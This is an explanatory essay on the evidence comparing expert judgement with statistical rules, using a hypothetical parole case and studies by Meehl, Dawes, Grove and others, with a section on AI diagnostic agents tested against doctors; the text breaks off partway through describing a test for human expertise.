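# Human expert judgement versus algorithms: performance evidence and interested advocacy

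## What is being compared, and what counts as an interest?

Many decisions about people rest on a forecast. A parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will offend again, and a doctor wants to know whether a patient will recover. An expert can make the forecast by studying the case, or somebody can apply a fixed rule to the facts. Researchers first compared the two methods in the 1920s, and psychologists have argued about them since Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. The rules have usually matched or beaten the experts. Most professionals went on using their judgement anyway, and many defend it. Critics of the professions suspect that income and status are part of the reason, while critics of the rules point out that some firms sell them and others save on salaries by using them.

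An invented case helps separate the accuracy of a forecast from the motives of the people who argue about it. Harris has served half of an eight-year sentence for burglary and is up for parole. His file records a first conviction at sixteen and three more since, a clean year in prison, a job offer from a cousin, and an interviewer's note that he was evasive about his drinking. The three parole board members read the file, discuss it for twenty minutes and conclude that he will stay out of trouble.

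A clerk scores the same file using a table that gives one point for each of five facts: a first conviction before the age of eighteen, three or more convictions, a breach of prison rules in the past year, no job to go to, and an interviewer who found the prisoner evasive. Harris gets three points. Of earlier parolees with three points, 40% went back to prison within a year. The state's rule is to refuse parole to anyone whose risk exceeds 35%, so Harris would stay in prison under this method, although the board would release him.

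An algorithm here means any explicit procedure that gives the same output for the same inputs. The points table is one, and so is a neural network. The clerk who applies the table practises mechanical combination, which older writers also call actuarial or statistical prediction. The board practises holistic judgement, because its members combine the facts in their heads. Older writers call this clinical judgement, whether it is made by doctors, parole boards or bank loan officers.

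### Collecting facts and combining them

Someone has to gather the evidence by interviewing Harris, calling the cousin and reading the prison log. Then someone has to combine the findings into one answer. The classic dispute is only about this second step, but much of the heated argument comes from people who think it is about gathering the evidence.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, complain that objectors confuse the kind of data with the way of combining it. Either kind of data can be combined either way. A psychologist can read a profile of test scores by eye or put the scores into an equation. A team can discuss a life history in a meeting or look up the same facts in a table, as some parole boards did to predict delinquency. An interviewer's impression that a prisoner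 was evasive is therefore no reason to prefer the board's judgement to the table, because the table can include that impression. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting which schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy had 30 items, one of which was a psychiatrist's verdict on whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. This subjective judgement was added to the total like any other item.

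*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study that separates the job of collecting information from the job of combining it. In Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was once untreatable, pathologists rated patients' biopsy slides on nine features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had very little to do with how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the nine separate ratings did better, though only modestly. So the pathologists had seen something in the slides that mattered, but lost it when they made their overall ratings. The formula still depended on them to rate the nine features.

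The line between the two jobs is blurred in places, as Dawes and colleagues admit. An interviewer who describes someone as "evasive" has already made a small judgement from pauses and tone. A pathologist's general impression of a slide could be called either a fact for the formula or a holistic judgement entered as if it were a fact.

Meehl set two rules for a fair comparison. The algorithm must be tested on cases other than the ones used to build it, because a table fitted to last year's parolees will look more accurate on them than it would on new ones. And both sides should work from exactly the same data. Many studies break this second rule, nearly always by letting the expert see more. If the expert still loses, the result is clear, but if the expert wins, nobody can tell whether the expert combined the facts better or merely had a fact that the algorithm lacked. Suppose a board member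 used to teach Harris and knows that he has stopped drinking. That is private information, something an expert knows about a case that is not among the algorithm's inputs. It raises different issues from skill at combining facts, so for now the board and the clerk have the same file.

Grove and Meehl reject the reply, often given by practitioners, that they use both methods and that the dispute is unnecessary. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject him. The board cannot half release Harris either. It could look at the table's result before voting, but someone still has to settle what happens when the board's judgement differs from that result.

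### Keeping score

Different measures of accuracy can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose the state releases 1,000 prisoners, regardless of what the parole board and the prediction table predicted, and counts how many return to prison within a year.

- Hit rate is the share of forecasts that come true: the board is right about 700 of the 1,000, so its hit rate is 70 per cent.
- Correlation with the outcome measures how closely ratings rise and fall with what happens, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one: if the prisoners whom the board rates riskiest go back to prison no more often than the rest, its correlation is about 0.
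- False alarms and misses are the two ways of being wrong: a false alarm marks Harris as a danger when he would have stayed out of trouble, and a miss marks him as safe when he goes on to burgle another house.
- Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies: of the prisoners to whom the table gives a 40 per cent risk, about 40 in 100 should go back.

A hit rate can be high simply because one outcome is common. In a Pennsylvania parole study that Dawes and colleagues report, about a quarter of parolees failed within a year, so predicting success for every one of them would have been right about 75 per cent of the time. None of the parole interviewers' ratings correlated above .06 with any of the outcomes. A formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules in the last year) reached .22. That is better, but squaring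 .22 gives only about 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so the formula also predicted poorly. Calibration can mislead too, since a table that gave every Pennsylvania prisoner a 25 per cent risk would have been almost perfectly calibrated but useless.

The records are also incomplete, because Pennsylvania could count failures only among the prisoners it released. The board granted parole in 84.7 per cent of its 743 final decisions, so few outcomes were missing. A strict board would leave many outcomes unknown, and could go on believing that everyone it refused was dangerous.

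The balance between false alarms and misses matters most for Harris. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published the earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of, covering 3,000 Illinois parolees. He counted 21 favourable or unfavourable facts for each man, without weighting them, and three prison psychiatrists gave their own opinions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of the cases undecided. This helps any forecaster, because the omitted cases tend to be the hard ones. Grove and Meehl reasonably score the result as a win for the tally, though someone who cared only about not holding harmless men might hesitate to agree.

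The state cannot determine from data alone how many harmless prisoners it should hold to prevent one burglary. Whoever set the line at 35 in 100 made that judgement. Raising the line to 45 would release Harris without changing the table or its accuracy.

In their survey of the research, Grove and Meehl converted hit rates and correlations to a common scale and counted a difference as decisive only if it exceeded a set threshold. That threshold corresponds to a hit rate of 60 per cent against 50, or a correlation of .57 against .50.

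### Three kinds of case for the board

The chair of the parole board hears that the clerk disagrees with her about Harris and that the state is considering letting the table decide. She objects, and her objection might be any of three things.

She might say that the board forecasts better than the table. This is a performance-based case because it rests on results that someone has measured or could measure. A year of records would help settle it.

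Or she might say that a man who stands to lose four more years of his life should hear the decision from people who can explain it and answer for it. This is a value-based case, resting on accountability, dignity or legitimacy, and it holds even if the table is more accurate. Both sides make such cases. When psychologists at the University of Oregon began to screen applicants for graduate study by a formula, and told applicants what the formula was, some people objected that this was "dehumanization", as Dawes and colleagues recall. The professors replied that it was more honest to tell people their chances before they paid the application fee. The two sides were arguing about how to treat applicants, and could have disagreed about that even if they agreed about who would make a good student.

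The chair also receives a fee for each hearing. If she would defend the board whether or not it forecast well, because she wants to keep the fee, she is making an interested case. An interested case is an argument that someone would make whether or not it were true, because they gain income, work, status or protection from blame if others accept it.

This last definition concerns the speaker, while the other two concern what the argument rests on, so one person can fit all three at once. The chair may think the board more accurate, believe sincerely in hearings, and need the money, and give the same speech to the legislature for all three reasons. An interested case can also be true. If the records show that the board is more accurate than the table, her fee doesn't change that. Her interest does make her word weaker evidence, since she would have said the same thing whether or not the board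 was more accurate. Grove and Meehl respect this distinction in their own polemic, answering 17 objections on the merits before they say anything about their opponents' motives.

### Who stands to gain

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) distinguishes a professional's primary interest, such as the welfare of patients, from secondary interests, such as money, advancement, recognition or favours to friends. A conflict of interest arises when a secondary interest might unduly influence a judgement about the primary one. The conflict exists whether or not it influences anyone, so pointing it out is not an accusation. Most secondary interests are legitimate. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, and the National Academies do not claim that it corrupts more than other secondary interests. They also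 exclude conflicts between two duties, such as when a chair is torn between reaching an accurate decision and giving a proper hearing.

Experts' most obvious interest is in their fees and jobs. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 social workers who write reports for judges and learn that two of them, using a formula, could do the work of all 20. The web page *Predictions based on the actuarial method* retells a story that Cohen and Hannigan published in 1978. In their account, Cohen found a way to predict which clients would stay with a clinic's programme, and the clinic fired her once it could make the predictions without her.

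Status and self-image can matter even where the job is safe. Grove and Meehl give the example of a law firm whose senior partners learn that paralegals with a few years' experience can predict an appeal court's rulings as well as they can. People also grow attached to theories, and dislike finding that a table with no theory in it predicts just as well. Another interest is control over one's work. The members of Harris's board decide what to ask him and how to interpret his answers, and a binding table would leave them with little to do except fill it in. People also want protection from blame, which can lead them to favour or oppose using a table. If Harris burgles again after his release, a member who followed the table can cite it in defence, but one who released him against its result will have to justify that decision.

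Those who sell or use algorithms also have financial interests. In 1996 an automated interpretation of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, cost about $30 a case. Grove and Meehl calculated that an equally accurate clinician paid $30 an hour would be cheaper, since most clinicians they had watched took between 10 and 40 minutes to interpret one. The vendor had no reason to advertise this. Employers have an interest in lower wage bills, so they stand to gain from redundancies like those of the 18 social workers. Meehl estimated that reaching a decision through a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

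An insurer that uses an algorithm to judge claims has an interest in paying fewer of them. It gains from every refusal, including mistaken ones, so it might profit more from an inaccurate algorithm than an accurate one if the errors tend to be refusals of valid claims.

Researchers, including Grove and Meehl, also have reputations at stake. But Grove and Meehl report that many of the people who ran the comparisons, Meehl among them, had hoped the results would favour the experts.

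### How an interest acts

The crudest way is deliberate advocacy, where the chair knows that the table forecasts better and tells the legislature the opposite. This surely happens, but it is hard to prove in any given case because one would have to show what she privately believes. The National Academies think outsiders usually cannot establish motives, which is a large part of why they prefer rules about circumstances.

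An interest can also bias a sincere belief. The US Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook* warns of researchers who let such interests take over "knowingly or unknowingly", and there is good experimental evidence for the unknowing kind. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. Organisers assigned sides at random and allowed 15 minutes to prepare, so nobody could have chosen a side out of conviction. Just before the debates began, the debaters thought a factual statement more likely to be true if it helped their side. They also rated their side's chances more highly in other rooms, where other people would be arguing. Neither an hour of hearing the opposing arguments nor raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 to 50 euros made much difference.

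The effects were modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation on those two measures, and there was only weak evidence that debaters' gifts to charity shifted. Wanting to win a round also differs from wanting to keep a salary. But a chair who has defended parole boards for twenty years has had much longer to persuade herself than the debaters, who had 15 minutes. Negotiators show a similar bias. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments and a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in which negotiators' ideas of a fair settlement leaned towards their own side. They attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the information.

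Companies can bias research by selecting whom to fund, even if no researcher lies or changes their views. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes drugs that doctors prescribed to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks. Cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Some wanted to count deaths, which takes years. Others were content to measure heartbeats, which takes days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Manufacturers funded researchers who measured heartbeats, and those researchers then published a great deal, wrote the textbooks and sat on the advisory panels. When one of them, Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial eventually showed that the drugs killed patients, by one estimate at least tens of thousands. The leading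 industry-funded researcher held the same views before and after receiving the funding.

Holman and Bruner support this with a simulation in which every researcher updates honestly on the evidence and funding affects nobody's beliefs. Funding researchers whose methods happen to favour the worse treatment still makes the community less likely to settle on the better one. The effect disappears if all the researchers start with the same methods, because the funder then has no differences in method to select for.

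Their subject is outside money, but the mechanism plausibly applies to professions too. People who trust conversation and experience apply to sit on parole boards, while those who trust tables find other work. The chair can then truthfully say that she believed in the board long before it paid her. Her two colleagues can say the same, so their agreement with her about the table is weaker evidence than it looks.

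## How accurate are experts compared with algorithms?

We need records of forecasts and outcomes to tell whether the board forecasts better than the table, because the chair's sincerity and her colleagues' agreement cannot settle the question. Researchers have been collecting such records since Burgess scored Illinois parolees in 1928, and they now have well over a hundred comparisons, on subjects from college grades to bankruptcy.

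### The early studies

Burgess predicted success for any man with at least ten of the 21 facts in his favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess was right about 86% of the men he expected to succeed and 51% of those he expected to fail. One psychiatrist scored 85% and 30% on the same two measures, and another scored 80% and 51%.

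These figures don't quite fit Grove and Meehl's account, in which the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success. Recht also reports two psychiatrists and 1,000 men, while Grove and Meehl report three psychiatrists and 3,000 men. Grove and Meehl attribute the lower number of men to an error in Meehl's 1954 book, and say that 1,000 men came from each of three prisons. In both accounts the tally did at least as well as the psychiatrists overall, but by Recht's figures, about half the men it marked as likely failures stayed out of trouble.

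In 1943 Sarbin compared counsellors with an equation at predicting the grades of college freshmen. The equation used only a student's aptitude test score and high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus an interviewer's notes, further test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about the student's hobbies and home life. They then interviewed the student themselves. The extra information doesn't seem to have helped them, since they predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did and men's grades worse, by 8% of the variance.

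Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy found a much larger gap. Across 343 patients and five grades of outcome, the 30-item scale predicted the correct grade about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Grove and Meehl suspect that even 45% overstates the psychiatrists' accuracy, because staff at the same hospital rated the patients' outcomes at a meeting.

Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. In all but one, the statistical method matched or beat the clinicians. Meehl scored the remaining study for the clinicians, but it turned out to contain a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. The studies were too few and too uneven in quality to settle much, but the book alarmed clinicians enough to prompt a long series of new comparisons.

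### Counting the studies

Grove and his colleagues gathered 136 studies of health or human behaviour, published in English since the 1920s, that contained 617 comparisons of experts with algorithms. The experts included psychologists, social workers, parole boards, admissions committees and medical specialists, and the algorithms ranged from a single cut-off score to early artificial intelligence programs.

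Grove included only studies that applied expert judgement and an algorithm to the same people, so that neither had easier cases. Grove also excluded studies in which the expert and the algorithm each had information the other lacked, but allowed one to have more than the other. The expert had more in most of the included studies, and the algorithm had more in none of them.

Grove took the median difference in each study as that study's result and applied the threshold described earlier, which Recht says is about five percentage points, though Grove and Meehl's own example is ten. The rule was more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64.

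Grove and Meehl would count the 64 ties in favour of the rule because it is cheaper. That is a sensible reason to choose the rule, but it isn't evidence about accuracy. A parole board that ties with the table forecasts as well as the table does, although most of the experts in these studies had more information than the rule. The threshold for a tie is also generous. A result of 58% against 50% counts as a tie, yet eight points would matter a good deal to a state that releases thousands of prisoners a year. However, Grove had to leave out studies that reported only "no significant difference" without figures. Some of these were presumably ties, so the true share of ties may be higher than 64 in 136.

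Grove had hoped to find a field in which experts excel, but the eight cases in which experts won had no profession or type of forecast in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these wins to chance and to the experts' extra information. Dawes and colleagues describe a medical case in which extra information gave the expert an advantage. A critical care doctor who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for acutely ill patients that lacked the doctor's private information. A later version, APACHE-III, beat doctors' judgement at predicting who would leave hospital alive.

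Surprisingly, neither years of practice nor years of training made much difference to how well experts did compared with the rule. A chair's twenty years on the board are therefore weak evidence that she would do better than the rule.

Later reviews have had similar results. Recht reports that Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compiled 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinicians. They drew on much the same decades of research as Grove, so their review is not a fully independent check.

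*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared holistic judgement with mechanical combination of data in hiring and university admissions, using forecasts of promotion, supervisors' ratings, performance in training and college grades. Holistic judgement consistently predicted less well, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation. For job performance, the mechanical method improved prediction by more than 50%, according to the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News. If holistic forecasts had a correlation of .30 with performance, for example, mechanical ones would have a correlation of more than .45. However, supervisors' ratings are themselves holistic judgements, so part of the mechanical method's advantage is in predicting other people's opinions.

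### Why crude rules win

Most of the winning rules are linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. Regression is the standard statistical method for choosing the weights, and it picks those that best fit past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls a model with such weights "proper" and a model with any other weights "improper". The clerk's table is improper because every fact in it counts for one point.

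In a study published in 1970, Goldberg gave 29 clinical psychologists the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, each made up of 11 MMPI scores, and asked them to tell the neurotic patients from the psychotic ones. He then built a linear model of each psychologist. He fitted it to the psychologist's own ratings rather than the patients' actual diagnoses, so it reflected only how that psychologist weighted the scores. The model was more accurate than the psychologist for 26 of the 29.

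A copy of an expert's general policy can do better than the expert because it applies that policy identically every time, while people are inconsistent. A psychologist who normally gives a certain score heavy weight will sometimes overlook it, or be swayed by the previous patient.

Dawes and Corrigan asked whether the experts' policies were worth copying. For each of five datasets, they drew 10,000 sets of random weights, keeping only the direction of each weight fixed so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and outcome. The last column shows how regression performed on cases not used to fit it.

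| Forecast | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
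| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better, in every row except the last, so the judges' views on which facts mattered most added very little. People contributed by choosing the facts and knowing whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes regards this as the real skill of experts, and thinks they are much worse at combining the facts.

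The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to give similar results. If one formula counts the first of two unrelated facts double and another counts the second double, the two formulas still correlate .80. When there are few past cases, regression can even predict worse than equal weights, because it fits chance features of those cases as well as real patterns. Dawes estimates that regression needs around 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula to match equal weights. Given enough cases, regression predicts better, as it did with Goldberg's patients, and Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas generally outperformed simple sums in their 136 studies.

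Not all of these judges were experts. Graduate students predicted the grades, and the ellipses were a laboratory exercise. The fourth row concerns a real admissions committee, but its .19 comes from only 23 students because the committee kept changing its rating scale. Goldberg's psychologists are the most useful group here, and they didn't do well.

Bank loan officers did better in a 1976 study by Libby. Given five financial ratios for each of 60 firms, 43 officers tried to identify the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years, and they were right 74% of the time. Libby found that 77% of the officers beat the linear models built to imitate them, which would make them an exception to Goldberg's result. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after correcting for some very skewed ratios and found that 72% of the models beat the officers. Dawes points out that 80% of the firms could be classified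 correctly using only the ratio of assets to liabilities. Nine of the 43 officers did better than that, and three did equally well.

Averages could hide a few brilliant experts, but only 5 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists beat equal weights and none beat regression. People often object that the researchers picked mediocre experts. Dawes replies that those who make this objection had had 25 years to produce better ones and hadn't done so.

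An admissions formula correlated .4 with later ratings, while the admissions committee's judgements correlated .2. When a dean was told this, he wrote back, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable at all. His logic is sound, but with correlations this low, neither the formula nor the committee could predict an individual applicant's later ratings with much accuracy.

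### The lens model equation

Dawes and colleagues use what psychologists call the lens model to split an expert's accuracy into parts. The expert sees the outcome only through a set of facts, as if through a lens. Suppose a board member rates the risk of 500 prisoners from their files. The equation is:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- r is her accuracy, meaning the correlation between her ratings and what the prisoners go on to do.
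- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the facts. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the file.
- Rs is the correlation between her ratings and the weighted sum that best imitates them. Inconsistency lowers it, and so does any use of the facts that a weighted sum cannot capture.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and measures how closely her weighting matches the best one.
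- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave over. It is above zero if her departures from her usual weighting tend to go the right way.

Suppose Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0. Her accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. A model of her ratings has no inconsistency, so its accuracy is G × Re, or 0.54. The best weighted sum has an accuracy of 0.60, which is 0.17 higher than hers. About 0.11 of that gap comes from departing from her own policy, and only 0.06 comes from having slightly wrong weights.

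If C is 0.3, the second half of the equation adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.14, and her accuracy rises to 0.58. She is then more accurate than the model of herself but less accurate than the best formula. To beat the formula, she would need a C above 0.35.

Much therefore depends on how large C is in practice. Dawes and colleagues report that it is consistently about zero when experts work from facts that can be coded, because only the part of their judgement that a weighted sum can imitate is related to the outcome. Grove and Meehl's review is consistent with this. An expert might see, for instance, that a job offer matters only for men with short records, and some formulas allow for such combinations. Excluding one very large study by Goldberg, those formulas improved the hit rate by only about two percentage points over plain sums. Private information could also raise C, but the board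 member in this example has only the file.

### Does the scoring decide the winner?

Recht accepts the results of Meehl's comparisons but argues that statistical rules beat intuition "almost by definition" under the conditions these comparisons need. Those conditions are a short list of possible outcomes, facts that a machine can read, and a score averaged over many cases.

His proof first sorts the cases into groups with identical facts. A forecaster who has only those facts must give every case in a group the same forecast. The average score depends on how often the outcome occurs in each group, and that frequency determines the best forecast.

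The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, with 1 for a return to prison and 0 for staying out, so lower scores are better. If 40 of 100 parolees whose files match Harris's return to prison, a forecast of .40 for all 100 scores .24. If the board instead gives half of them .20 and the other half .60, based on hunches unrelated to who returns, it scores .28. Each distinction the board draws without grounds worsens its score. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because choosing the measure determines the best procedure.

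The proof is sound, but it establishes less than "almost by definition" suggests. An expert can still match the best forecast. A board member with a good feel for how often men like Harris return would say .40, the same as the table. The proof also concerns the best possible rule, which nobody knows until the outcomes are in. Burgess didn't have that rule, and neither did Dawes and Corrigan, who drew their weights at random. Recht can explain why experts so rarely beat a good rule on the same facts, but explaining why they lose to a bad one required measuring how inconsistent they are.

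Recht also lists ways a rule can fail. It may use too few facts or too many, or its data may have gaps. Populations also change, and medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well. This leaves room for a performance-based case for human judgement, since a board could well outperform a table that nobody has updated since 1990. Dawes and colleagues argue, however, that it is easy to refit a formula to new outcomes, whereas few clinicians check what became of their patients.

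An older objection is that averages don't apply to individuals. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he either will or won't, depending on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave what looks like the right answer in 1952, arguing that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be as useless as the statistician's tables.

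Finally, Recht argues that people care about what happens to them, not about the average, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score includes. That may be a good reason to keep the parole board, but it is an argument about values and doesn't support a chair's claim to forecast better than an algorithm.

### AI systems against doctors

Meehl thought that rules could compete with clinicians on multiple-choice questions, but that open-ended questions needed a clinician. Unlike a points table, a language model can interview a patient, and researchers have begun to compare language models with doctors on the whole job of gathering facts, combining them and deciding what to do.

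*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a system the researchers built to work inside an isolated copy of a hospital's electronic records. They tested it on the records of real emergency patients from a Boston hospital. A second language model played the patient, answering from the documented history. MIRA typed its questions, ordered tests, received the results from the original record and named a diagnosis. German doctors did the same through a screen designed to look like hospital software.

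MIRA was right in 87.8% of 311 cases. Four board-certified doctors, who divided the cases among themselves, were right 78.1% of the time. A second group of six doctors, four of them still in training, was right 71.1% of the time. The gap between MIRA and the board-certified doctors would count as a decisive win under Grove's threshold. That gap was widest for pancreatitis, at 95.2% against 78.6%, and there was no gap for pancreatic cancer.

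Unlike in the older comparisons, each side chose which facts to collect, and MIRA collected more. It ordered 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, while the board-certified doctors ordered 28.3%. It also asked for physical examination findings more often. In Grove's 136 studies the rule never had more information than the expert, but here MIRA often did. The doctors could have ordered the same tests. However, the researchers offered no ready-made panels, so anyone who wanted a set of blood tests had to pick them one by one from a list of 246, which is tedious for a person but not for a language model. MIRA's lead may be due as much to thorough ordering as to better reasoning from the results.

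The choice of patients matters even more. Every patient had one of eight diagnoses, and the researchers kept only those whose diagnosis on admission matched the final one, so the Boston doctors who admitted them had already diagnosed them correctly. The 78.1% therefore does not indicate how often doctors misdiagnose such patients in a real emergency department, and the test cannot show how MIRA would perform on patients whom real doctors misdiagnose.

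The journal's referees raised further problems in the *Peer Review File*, which concerns an earlier version of the paper without the board-certified group. One pointed out that the study left out patients with several illnesses or vague symptoms, as well as delays and shortages. If someone ordered a test that the Boston doctors hadn't, no result came back. Another referee thought the task suited an AI agent better than a human, since medicine involves much more than a records system. MIRA read a doctor's findings rather than examining patients itself.

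A referee also found that a scoring rule had determined which side won, much as Recht would predict. The earlier version reported that the system matched 94.6% of patients' existing prescriptions and the doctors 5.1%. The system's instructions required it to list every drug, but the doctors could write "continue home meds", which is good practice. The scoring counted that as no match.

All the patients in the main test needed admission to hospital, so Ferber and colleagues added a separate test of 80 constructed cases in which some could go home. MIRA admitted everyone who needed admission. Among the patients who could have gone home, it also admitted 6 of the 20 with a blood clot in the lung and 3 of the 22 with pneumonia. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients may give tidier answers than real ones, and that the underlying language model may have seen some of the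 Boston records in training, in which case the scores are too high.

The MIRA results also raise a doubt about consistency, the main strength of the older rules. Any detail of a case can change a language model's answer, while a points table uses only the items it lists. When the researchers changed the patient's sex in 80 cases, MIRA's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, about as much as its lead over the board-certified doctors. The drop was not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons, and sex is relevant to some of these diagnoses. Still, 80 cases are too few to rule out a real effect of that size.

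Google's AMIE, which *Nature* covered at the same time, plans a patient's care over several visits. According to Nature Asia, it matched doctors in overall reasoning about treatment and did better on precision and following guidelines. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, writing in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), stresses that both are research systems that no hospital uses yet.

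Both systems also run on base models that were out of date by the time the papers appeared, as The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes. MIRA used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A newer model would probably score higher on the same 311 records, but only a trial in a working emergency department could establish whether it would also do better with a confused patient who has three illnesses and no clear diagnosis.

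## When do experts know something the algorithm does not?

So far the parole board and the clerk have worked from the same file. In practice, experts often know things that aren't in the file. For example, a board member who used to teach Harris may know that he has stopped drinking. The strongest performance-based case for experts rests on such knowledge, and its best-known example comes from Meehl, the leading advocate of formulas.

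### The broken leg

Suppose a sociologist's formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the formula's prediction. In his 1954 book, Meehl explained that the formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the sociologist's data. The sociologist can still predict what the professor will do because he knows that people with broken legs have trouble getting about.

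Meehl returned to the subject in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* He wrote that we usually have to use our heads because there is no formula. When a formula exists and disagrees with our heads, he would overrule it if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

A broken leg is obvious, since anyone can see the cast, and it almost certainly stops the professor from going. A headache might lower the probability from 90% to 70%, but the best prediction would still be that the professor goes. Broken legs are also rare. If one professor in five had one, the sociologist could add the item to the formula and measure its effect.

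An expert who often finds exceptions is probably imagining most of them, and the errors soon add up. Suppose the table is right about 700 of 1,000 prisoners, and ten of its errors are men it marks as dangerous who have since become too ill to reoffend. If the board reverses only those ten forecasts, it gets 710 right. If it also reverses another 190 on hunches unrelated to who reoffends, the total falls to 632, because the table was right about roughly 134 of those men and wrong about 56. At this rate, the gain from ten real exceptions offsets the loss from about 24 imaginary ones. If the table were right 90% of the time, it would offset the loss from only 12.

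Meehl's standard looks too strict for cases close to a cut-off, but a board that acted on every small fact would be back to holistic judgement. Harris's estimated risk is 40% and the state's limit is 35%, so his old teacher's news would change the decision if it lowered that estimate by just over five percentage points. Almost every case has small facts like this, some favourable and some not, and nobody has measured their effects.

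### Which intuitions deserve trust

Experts can't always put what they know into words. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuition of fire commanders, wrote a joint paper in 2009 on when to trust intuition. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* summarises their two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that observable cues reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and reliable feedback, to learn those regularities.

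Kahneman and Klein thought that firefighting largely meets both conditions. A fire commander has seen many fires and usually finds out within minutes whether the current one is behaving as expected. Picking individual shares fails the first condition because share prices are close to unpredictable, so practice can teach little. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has long defended intuition against Kahneman's criticisms, also ties it to long training with feedback, according to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*.

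Parole boards get poor feedback on their decisions. Members may wait months to hear that a parolee has reoffended, if they hear at all, and they never learn what the prisoners they refused would have done. This could be one reason Grove found that experience made so little difference. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* likewise puts the quality of practice above the number of hours and calls accurate feedback crucial.

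An expert who meets both conditions has had the chance to learn something, but may still do worse than an algorithm, because an environment regular enough for a person to learn from is usually regular enough to fit a formula to. Experts are more likely to add something where the cues are reliable but nobody records them, such as how ill a patient looks. Researchers can test whether a given group of experts picks up such cues.

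### Swapping the judgements

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, built their test on a simple fact. Two prisoners with the same answers to all five questions get the same score from the table, and from any other algorithm that uses only those five answers. If the board can still tell which of them will reoffend, it must be using something else. The test has four steps:

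1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the expert's two judgements if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled judgements do as well as the real ones.

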